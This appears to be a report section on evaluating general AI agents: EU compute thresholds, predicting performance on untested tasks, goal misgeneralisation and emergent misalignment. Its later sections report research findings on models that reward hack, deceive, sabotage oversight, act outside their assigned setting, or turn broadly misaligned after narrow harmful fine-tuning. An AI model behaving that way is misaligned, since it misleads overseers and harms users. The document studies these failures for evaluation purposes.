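The Commission chose the amount of computation used in training as its main indicator. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve oversight and closer examination, because it can be quantified and correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of compute thresholds, and describe the figure of 10²⁶ operations, on which policymakers seemed to be converging at the time, as rather arbitrary.

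The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold, because it is meant to identify general models and not only the most dangerous ones. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft proposed 10²² FLOP. The final figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset.

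This test is only indicative. A model above the 10²³ FLOP threshold can fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, for example because it only transcribes speech. A model below the threshold can qualify if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are also not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Gato shows how loosely compute can track the number of tasks. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Gato trained for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, which gives

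$$6 \times (1.18 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.2 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Gato's training compute is about a twenty-seventh of the threshold, although the model has slightly more than a billion parameters and performs hundreds of tasks. It falls short because it was trained on far less data than current models of its size. Whether it would still qualify depends on what counts as a distinct task and as competent performance, since many of its tasks are nearly identical and Reed and colleagues describe its conversation as often superficial or incorrect. A robot policy that generates only movements would not meet the indicative test at any level of compute, because it produces no language, images or video.

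Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

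Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act requires evaluation only of those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Providers must test these models, including by simulating attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These requirements come closest to whole-agent assessment because they apply before anyone has specified a use.

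### When a fine-tuned model counts as a new one

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model may become the legal provider of the modified version. The guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, reserve this for modifications that cause "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicator is again compute:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

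If the original training used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for instance, a company would have to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP on its modification. Companies that build on a model often don't know and can't estimate how much compute its developer used. In that case, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, they can instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

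A company whose changes to a model exceed the limit usually has to document only those changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the limit and presents this as a way for developers to build on existing models without heavy paperwork.

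But the amount of compute used to fine-tune a model doesn't measure how much the model changed. Gato is an example, though it is probably too small for the rules to apply. It was fine-tuned on 500 real demonstrations of blue-on-green stacking. If these were about as long as its simulated stacking episodes, which average about 63,000 tokens, even a hundred passes through them would have used less than 1% of Gato's original training compute. Yet the fine-tuned model could achieve a goal missing from its earlier data. One more stacking skill is hardly a significant change in capabilities, but a small amount of fine-tuning could also remove a language model's refusals or improve a dangerous skill.

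The one-third rule therefore leaves most of the responsibility for fine-tuned versions with the original provider. This is reasonable if that provider tests what its model could do after others fine-tune it, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model. If it tests only the version it releases, the rules for general-purpose models may not require anyone to test the fine-tuned versions.

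## Can results on tested tasks predict untested ones?

Test results predict fairly well how language models will do on similar written questions, but the predictions get worse as the new questions become less like the tested ones. There is much less evidence about the longer tasks that agents carry out. Whether results carry over to untested tasks matters for the dispute over whether to assess a general agent as a whole or use by use. If an agent's results on one set of tasks predict how it will do on others, a general agent is easier to anticipate than a collection of specialists, but otherwise each new use needs its own test.

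### Capability and generality

An average score hides which tasks an agent failed. Two agents can both solve half of a test, one by solving the easier half and the other by solving an unpredictable mixture of easy and hard tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate these cases by plotting success against difficulty. If $\psi(h)$ is the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves, its capability is the area under the curve:

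$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

Generality depends on how tightly the agent's successes are packed onto the easier tasks. The calculation starts from the spread, $S$, and generality is its reciprocal:

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\, dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has zero spread and infinite generality. The spread grows as an agent fails more easy tasks and solves more hard ones.

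The table compares two invented agents on tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Neither solves anything harder.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, difficulty 0 to 5 | 90% | 50% |
| Tasks solved, difficulty 5 to 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability, $\Psi$ | 5 | 5 |
| $M$ | 15 | 25 |
| Spread, $S$ | 2.2 | 5 |
| Generality, $\Gamma$ | 0.45 | 0.20 |

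If an evaluator predicts that each agent will solve a new task of difficulty 3, the prediction will be right 90% of the time for agent A but only half the time for agent B. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise conclude that general agents are more predictable if the evaluator can tell how difficult a task is, because in the ideal case, a completely general agent that solves one task also solves every easier one.

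Low generality makes an agent hard to predict from task difficulty, but other features of the tasks may still predict its results. If half the tasks at each difficulty use text and half use images, agent B might solve all the text tasks and none of the image tasks. Its result on a new task would then be predictable from the task's format but not from its difficulty.

Some real programs behave a little like this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how well 48 people and 12 programs worked out the missing letters in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on these progressions but failed simple ones that followed a different pattern.

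To use the metric on an untested task, an evaluator needs to know the task's difficulty in advance. For the letter puzzles, the researchers calculated difficulty from the series itself. For Atari games, they estimated it from the scores of a human player or of the AI systems under comparison. The 23 systems looked very general, averaging above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this method gives no difficulty for a game that nobody has played. The choice of difficulty measure can also change the conclusions. Among programs that classify flowers, the more capable ones were less general under one measure (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general under another (0.11).

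### One number behind many scores

Prediction would be easier if a single number explained most of an agent's results. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. In its simplest form, factor analysis splits each score into two parts:

$$x_{jk} = \lambda_k\, g_j + e_{jk}$$

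Here $x_{jk}$ is the standardised score of person or model $j$ on test $k$, $g_j$ is the general factor, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{jk}$ is everything else. If $e_{jk}$ is usually small, a few tests are enough to estimate $g_j$ and predict scores on the others.

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac reported evidence that language models' abilities are related too, but their title left open whether this indicates general intelligence or only achievement. The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model, which also relies on those results being correlated.

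A strong common factor can still be nearly useless for predicting where a particular model will fail. Suppose ten old models score around 20 on both a coding test and a geography test, and ten new ones score around 80 on both. Within each generation, the two scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the tests is about 0.97, but the common factor behind it mostly separates new models from old ones. Among the new models the correlation is zero, so an evaluator can't use a new model's coding score to predict whether it is better or worse than its peers at geography.

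Real samples also mix very different models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models whose average accuracy ranged from 10% to 84%. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 68%, close to the 70% scored by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Across the sample, larger models knew more, while models trained to reason step by step were better at mathematics and logic. These two models therefore probably have different strengths, which their average scores don't show.

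A common factor also depends on which agents are in the group. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding many copies of one specialised program to a sample could make the other agents look unusual. An individual can be general even if the group has no dominant factor. When 496 people attempted a set of mazes, no factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some of them solved nearly every maze up to their own difficulty limit.

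Most versions of item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, cannot predict results on questions that nobody has answered, as Zhou and colleagues note. The method estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question, then uses the gap between them to calculate the chance of a correct answer. It usually estimates a question's difficulty from other test-takers' answers to that question.

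### Predicting success from what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by rating questions on what they require. They wrote a scoring guide for each of 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five are branches of knowledge. The other two, how unusual a question is and how much it contains, can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question with ten easy sums gives a model ten chances to make a mistake.

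A language model used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). Another rating measured how hard the answer was to guess. The team then estimated each model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other difficulties from distorting the estimate, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher.

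Comparing a model's ability profile with a question's demand profile gives a rough prediction of whether the model will succeed. If the model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the demand is 4. An average score doesn't provide this explanation, and it gives every question the same predicted chance of success regardless of difficulty.

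For more precise predictions, the team trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model, using each question's ratings and whether the model had answered it correctly. They measured how well the predictor separated successes from failures. The measure is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

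The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a language model to predict success directly from the text of the question. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Where the new questions come from | Predictor using demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Calibration error with demand ratings |
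|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used to train the predictor | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4 points |

The last row is the most relevant to untested uses. With demand ratings, the predictor still ordered the two questions correctly three times out of four on new benchmarks. A third predictor, which used numerical summaries of the words in each question, matched the others fairly closely on familiar tasks but fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. So a method that predicts familiar tasks well may have learned only superficial features of them.

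However, accuracy fell more for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, it dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a shortage of very hard questions. When a model succeeds on nearly everything, there are few failures to learn its limits from. They also suggest that covering more combinations of demands would raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level on familiar ones, but they have not shown this.

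The predictions also concern single answers to written questions. The study included few tasks that required a model to interact with an environment, and none that involved robots. Success on longer tasks may be harder to predict because small errors accumulate. If an agent completes each of 20 steps with probability 0.95 and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes the task 36% of the time. With 0.97 per step, it finishes 54% of the time, so an error of two points in the predicted success rate for each step becomes an error of 18 points for the whole task.

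### Different limits in different kinds of work

For agents, the most widely used measure of a task's difficulty is how long it takes a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human professionals take, at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, but covered only software and research.

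METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other kinds of work. Horizons were fairly similar for software, competition mathematics and scientific questions, but roughly 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its graphical interface. A model that could complete an hour-long programming task about half the time might therefore have failed at a much shorter task that involved clicking through menus.

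Epoch AI makes the same point with OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of the tasks, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. So the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, unless the evaluator also knows what kind of task it is.

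These results limit what a common factor can predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting points. Progress in programming may therefore indicate progress in computer use without showing how well a model uses computers. Closing a 100-fold gap requires about 6.6 doublings, which would take nearly four years at the seven-month doubling time METR originally found for software, or a little over two years at a four-month doubling time.

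The estimates are also uncertain within software. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving in 2025. With 14 independent tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths, which reduces the uncertainty only if success falls with length as the curve assumes.

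METR has since revised the suite. METR (2026) still finds that horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 when it combines the new results with the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This is only partly independent evidence for the original trend, because the early part still relies on the original tests. It is also weak evidence about other kinds of work, since the suite still consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

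METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the suite gives little more than a lower limit for the strongest models. Even an accurate eight-hour horizon would not mean a model could do any eight hours of an employee's work. METR compares the horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time, because an experienced employee knows things about the organisation that are missing from the task description.

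An evaluator could allow for this unevenness by testing a few tasks from each domain and using the results to predict performance on the domain's other tasks. This takes much less work than testing every use. But the evaluator still has to decide where each domain ends, and a new use may combine several. For example, an agent that writes excellent code may fail to deliver it if the last step requires navigating an unfamiliar website.

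### What competence shows about an agent's knowledge

Another approach is to ask what an agent must know to do well on the tested tasks. If it needs an accurate model of how its environment works, that model could also help with untested tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent does need such a model under certain conditions. They define a world model as an estimate, for every situation and action, of how likely each next situation is. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu, for example, counts any learned representation that captures how an environment is structured or changes.

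The theorem concerns an agent that takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the machine, then start it", or a choice between sequences. The depth of the goal, $n$, is the largest number of subgoals in any sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\, P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

where $\delta$ is the largest failure rate allowed. Because the comparison is with the best possible agent, a competent agent may still fail often at a goal that depends on luck.

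The environment must also have a finite number of situations, rules that never change, and at least two available actions. It must let the agent see exactly which situation it is in and get from any situation to any other. The agent must always act the same way given the same goal and history.

The proof shows how to find out what such an agent knows by offering it bets. Suppose pressing a button starts a machine with an unknown probability. The evaluator gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

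- turn left first, and then have the machine start on at most $k$ of the next 100 presses
- turn right first, and then have it start on more than $k$

The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If the machine starts 70% of the time, a good agent turns right when $k$ is 20 and left when $k$ is 90. The evaluator repeats the question with different values of $k$, and the value at which the agent switches from right to left gives an estimate close to 70%. The evaluator doesn't need to watch the machine or look inside the network.

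Repeating this for every situation and action gives a complete world model. If $P$ is a true probability and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, the error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table shows this limit when the true probability is 50%.

| Maximum goal depth, $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ = 10% | Failure rate $\delta$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 points | 32 points |
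| 101 | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |

Longer goals improve the estimate much more than a lower failure rate does. Even an agent that fails fairly often must have learned an accurate world model if it can handle very long goals. But an evaluator relying on the estimate could still overlook a rare accident. For an event with a true probability of 1%, the error limit at a goal length of $n = 101$ and a failure rate of $\delta = 10\%$ is about 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate could be zero.

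### The exception for agents that only look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for an agent that only has to achieve goals on its next step. Such an agent might press the left button because it is more likely than the right one to open a door. It could make that choice whether the left button works 2% or 98% of the time. Even if the agent always chooses best, its behaviour sets no useful limit on any single probability.

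This exception depends on which goals an agent can achieve, regardless of how developers trained it. Gato learned only by predicting the next token, but the theorem would still apply if Gato could achieve a wide enough range of long goals in an environment that met the conditions. Its policy would then have to contain a model of that environment.

### What an evaluator could infer

If an agent met the conditions, an evaluator could use the recovered model to plan for goals the agent had never attempted. For example, the evaluator could work out, without asking a warehouse robot to enter a locked room, whether its policy contained enough information to find a route in. The proof requires tests of only a small set of either-or goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning certain simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to do any other task in the same environment.

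This would support the whole-agent view that abilities can extend far beyond the tested tasks, but it would not predict success on any particular untested task. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could have an accurate model and still choose badly when given a new goal. It could also know more than the method recovers, because poor planning can keep that knowledge from showing in its behaviour. The recovered model therefore doesn't set a lower or upper limit on what the agent will do.

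The premise is also hard to meet in practice, because the evaluator needs a limit on the agent's failure rate for each goal used in the proof, and a good benchmark average does not provide one. An experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that the method can tolerate some failures. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the recovered models still had low average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

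Real environments are much larger. Twenty situations and five actions give at most 2,000 probabilities to estimate, whereas 30 on-off switches can be set in more than a billion ways. The condition that the agent can always return to an earlier situation is also unrealistic. It excludes deleting the only copy of a file or breaking a machine beyond repair, which are among the actions an evaluator would most want to anticipate.

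The original theorem requires an agent always to act the same way, which would exclude many current agents because language models often choose their words partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, so meeting a weaker requirement would show nothing about what an agent knew. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not act at random. Each of these goals is a choice between two sequences, whereas the original proof combines a very large number.

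The extension to environments that the agent cannot fully see is less useful than it sounds, because it still defines goals by the true situation, so an agent could achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals instead refer only to what the agent can observe, the result no longer holds in general. For example, an agent in total darkness could do as well as possible on such goals while knowing nothing about the room. Cifuentes adds that the proof gives the agent unlimited time, so moving at random eventually succeeds, and that penalising delay might make the theorem false. Real agents often cannot observe everything that matters, and their users care about delay.

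Even under ideal conditions, the theorem applies only to new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment requires additional knowledge about causes. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on together. A robot can plan around both without knowing which one triggers the other. But if a technician disconnects the light, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the alarm will still sound. Success at many goals in one building therefore does not show that a robot will cope in another, and an evaluator would need to test it there.

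## Do goals and habits carry over along with skills?

Goals and habits can carry over to new tasks, but not reliably along with skills. An agent can keep its skills in a new setting and use them for the wrong purpose, and a language model can learn a bad habit in narrow training and then show it on unrelated subjects.

Gato's own earlier actions are part of its input, which is one way it can make the kind of mistake Reed and colleagues warned about, such as fighting in the wrong context. If two tasks look alike and its first actions happen to suit the wrong one, it may carry on with that task. Reed and colleagues call this "self-delusion" and use demonstration prompts to reduce it.

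Later research has concentrated on two other problems. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but the goal its developers intended does not. To detect this, an evaluator has to change the setting so that the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions. In emergent misalignment, training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Detecting this requires comparing the model's conduct on unrelated subjects before and after the training.

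### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the level ended when the agent reached it. The agent learned to do this well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still moved competently through the levels but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

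The training score could not have revealed the fault. If $R$ is the actual reward, for reaching the coin, and $R'$ is an imagined reward for reaching the right-hand end, then in training

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau) \quad \text{for every episode } \tau$$

If the coin is always at the right end of the level, an agent that has learned to get the coin and an agent that has learned only to run right get the same score, however many levels they play. This is not reward hacking, because the developers rewarded the right thing throughout and the agent still learned to pursue something else.

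Even on the altered levels, an agent can get the coin without trying to. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent often runs into the coin on its way. The 3.63-point difference could come entirely from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. The original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, which was enough to teach robust movement, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

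The substitute goal does not have to match the real one perfectly. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected more keys than it could use before opening the last chests.

It is also hard to work out an agent's goal by examining its network. The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose actions and a second that estimated how promising each situation was. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, with or without a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The first part had learned to move right and the second to rate being near the wall highly, but neither had learned to value the coin.

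Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. An agent that had only memorised a series of movements would get stuck when the level changed and do little harm. The skill transfer that supporters of breadth hope for therefore makes this failure possible, and evidence of it is a reason to check an agent's goals more closely.

### From games to language models

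Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They count a model as capable of a task if a little prompting or fine-tuning can make it do the task well. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if the model achieves that goal without such help. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model could achieve the intended goal in a new setting but its behaviour fits a different goal. The definition does not assume that the model wants anything or represents a goal internally.

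In one experiment, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate $6 + 2$, it first asked, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to answer once it knew all the values, but every example also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

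Another case arose without anyone designing it. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a bad order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was less harmful than competently following the wrong bot.

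An agent's own success can also put it in conditions it rarely saw in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes of a game with apples, shields and monsters. Monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this because they included periods without monsters. More varied training is the obvious remedy, but developers have to anticipate which variations will matter.

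These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce it. A formal result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has the same limit. It shows that an agent trained to satisfy an evaluator may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest, even if every verdict during training is correct, because both strategies earn the same score until the evaluator makes a mistake.

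Direct evidence on current language-model agents is thin. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent navigate a grid towards a stated goal. It did worse on harder grids but coped with changes that didn't affect difficulty, and its internal activity contained a rough map of its position and the goal. The study tests whether the agent pursues the goal in its instructions, but not whether training gave it a substitute goal. This question matters in practice because METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had acted outside their assigned setting.

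### Insecure code and Nazi praise

The best-known evidence that a bad habit can spread comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who published it in 2025 and later in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

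Two control conditions help explain why. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broadly misaligned models in the original tests. The second control matters more, because the model still learned to write the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the teaching request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write flawed code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect of the unexplained insecure code was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

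The standard test has eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and a coherent answer below 30 counts as misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used these questions in *Conditional misalignment* to test the effect of diluting the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each question normally, then again with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

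| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, template | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model could thus look almost entirely safe in the usual test but give misaligned answers a quarter of the time when the format resembled its training data. The template itself contains nothing harmful. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

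This method also qualifies the original control result by showing that an innocent explanation for insecure code greatly weakens the spread of misalignment but does not always stop it. When Dubiński and colleagues added a teaching request to the questions, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with such an explanation gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate was 0.3% for GPT-4o and near zero for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code.

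### How much the effect varies

The rate depends heavily on the model and the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and giving dangerous information. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

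$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of bad answers. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate. The table averages the results over the datasets.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in coherent answers | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 points | −6.7 points |
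| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Model size does not explain the differences. Some of Ministral's shift may be lost competence, since a model that understands less also gives more wrong answers. Qwen3.8-27B appears unaffected, but it may just have learned less from the data, because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

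After fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset, these models averaged 0.00 on the eight standard questions but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. A researcher who used only the standard questions would have wrongly concluded that nothing had spread. Across all the datasets, those questions were a fair guide to the overall size of the change but a poor guide to what kind of change it was. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the rate changed substantially when researchers altered the response format, the judge or the threshold.

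Despite these weaknesses, the effect is not an artefact. Control models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no shift. Some other kinds of training data can also produce much larger effects than insecure code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. As with the skills in NitroGen, the habit was generally strongest close to the training data, in this case on questions about safety and harm, but the model also gave bad answers about its worldview and everyday relationships.

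### When a model learns to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but reward hacking can arise by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack during the company's production reinforcement learning also became misaligned more broadly. After later training on human feedback, some misalignment remained, but only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues later produced a similar pattern with insecure code.

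OpenAI's results on cheating were more mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Its main measure counts only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a model could become less honest without scoring as broadly misaligned. That dishonesty would still matter to someone evaluating an agent that works unsupervised.

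According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's setting. During training, developers add a statement that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that reward hacking is allowed on these tasks. The model may still learn to cheat, but the cheating no longer implies that the assistant is dishonest, much as insecure code has an innocent explanation when a user requests it for teaching.

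Their own experiments show that the protection can fail when the inoculation prompt reappears in testing. They trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that told it to answer trivia incorrectly and handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. With the same prompt in the test, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The second setup is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. In that setup, a similar harmless prompt and one with the opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers. Inoculation therefore looks useful, provided that evaluators also test the model with the inoculation prompt and variations on it.

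### Reversal, and the spread of good conduct

Emergent misalignment can be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code in their test, and that even harmless data unrelated to alignment could restore good behaviour. Good behaviour can therefore also spread from a narrow set of examples. But the model had behaved well before the harmful training, so the examples may only have returned it to an earlier state. The results do not show that training a model to behave well in one domain would make it behave well in domains where it never had.

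Dubiński and colleagues looked hardest for misalignment that survives retraining, and they found little after longer retraining. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. With the Python template, the rate of misaligned answers was still ten times as high as without it, but it was only 0.41%, or about one answer in 240. They present this as a failure to remove the problem, which is literally true. The retraining had nearly solved the problem for a user who asks one question, but one in 240 could still be far too many for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

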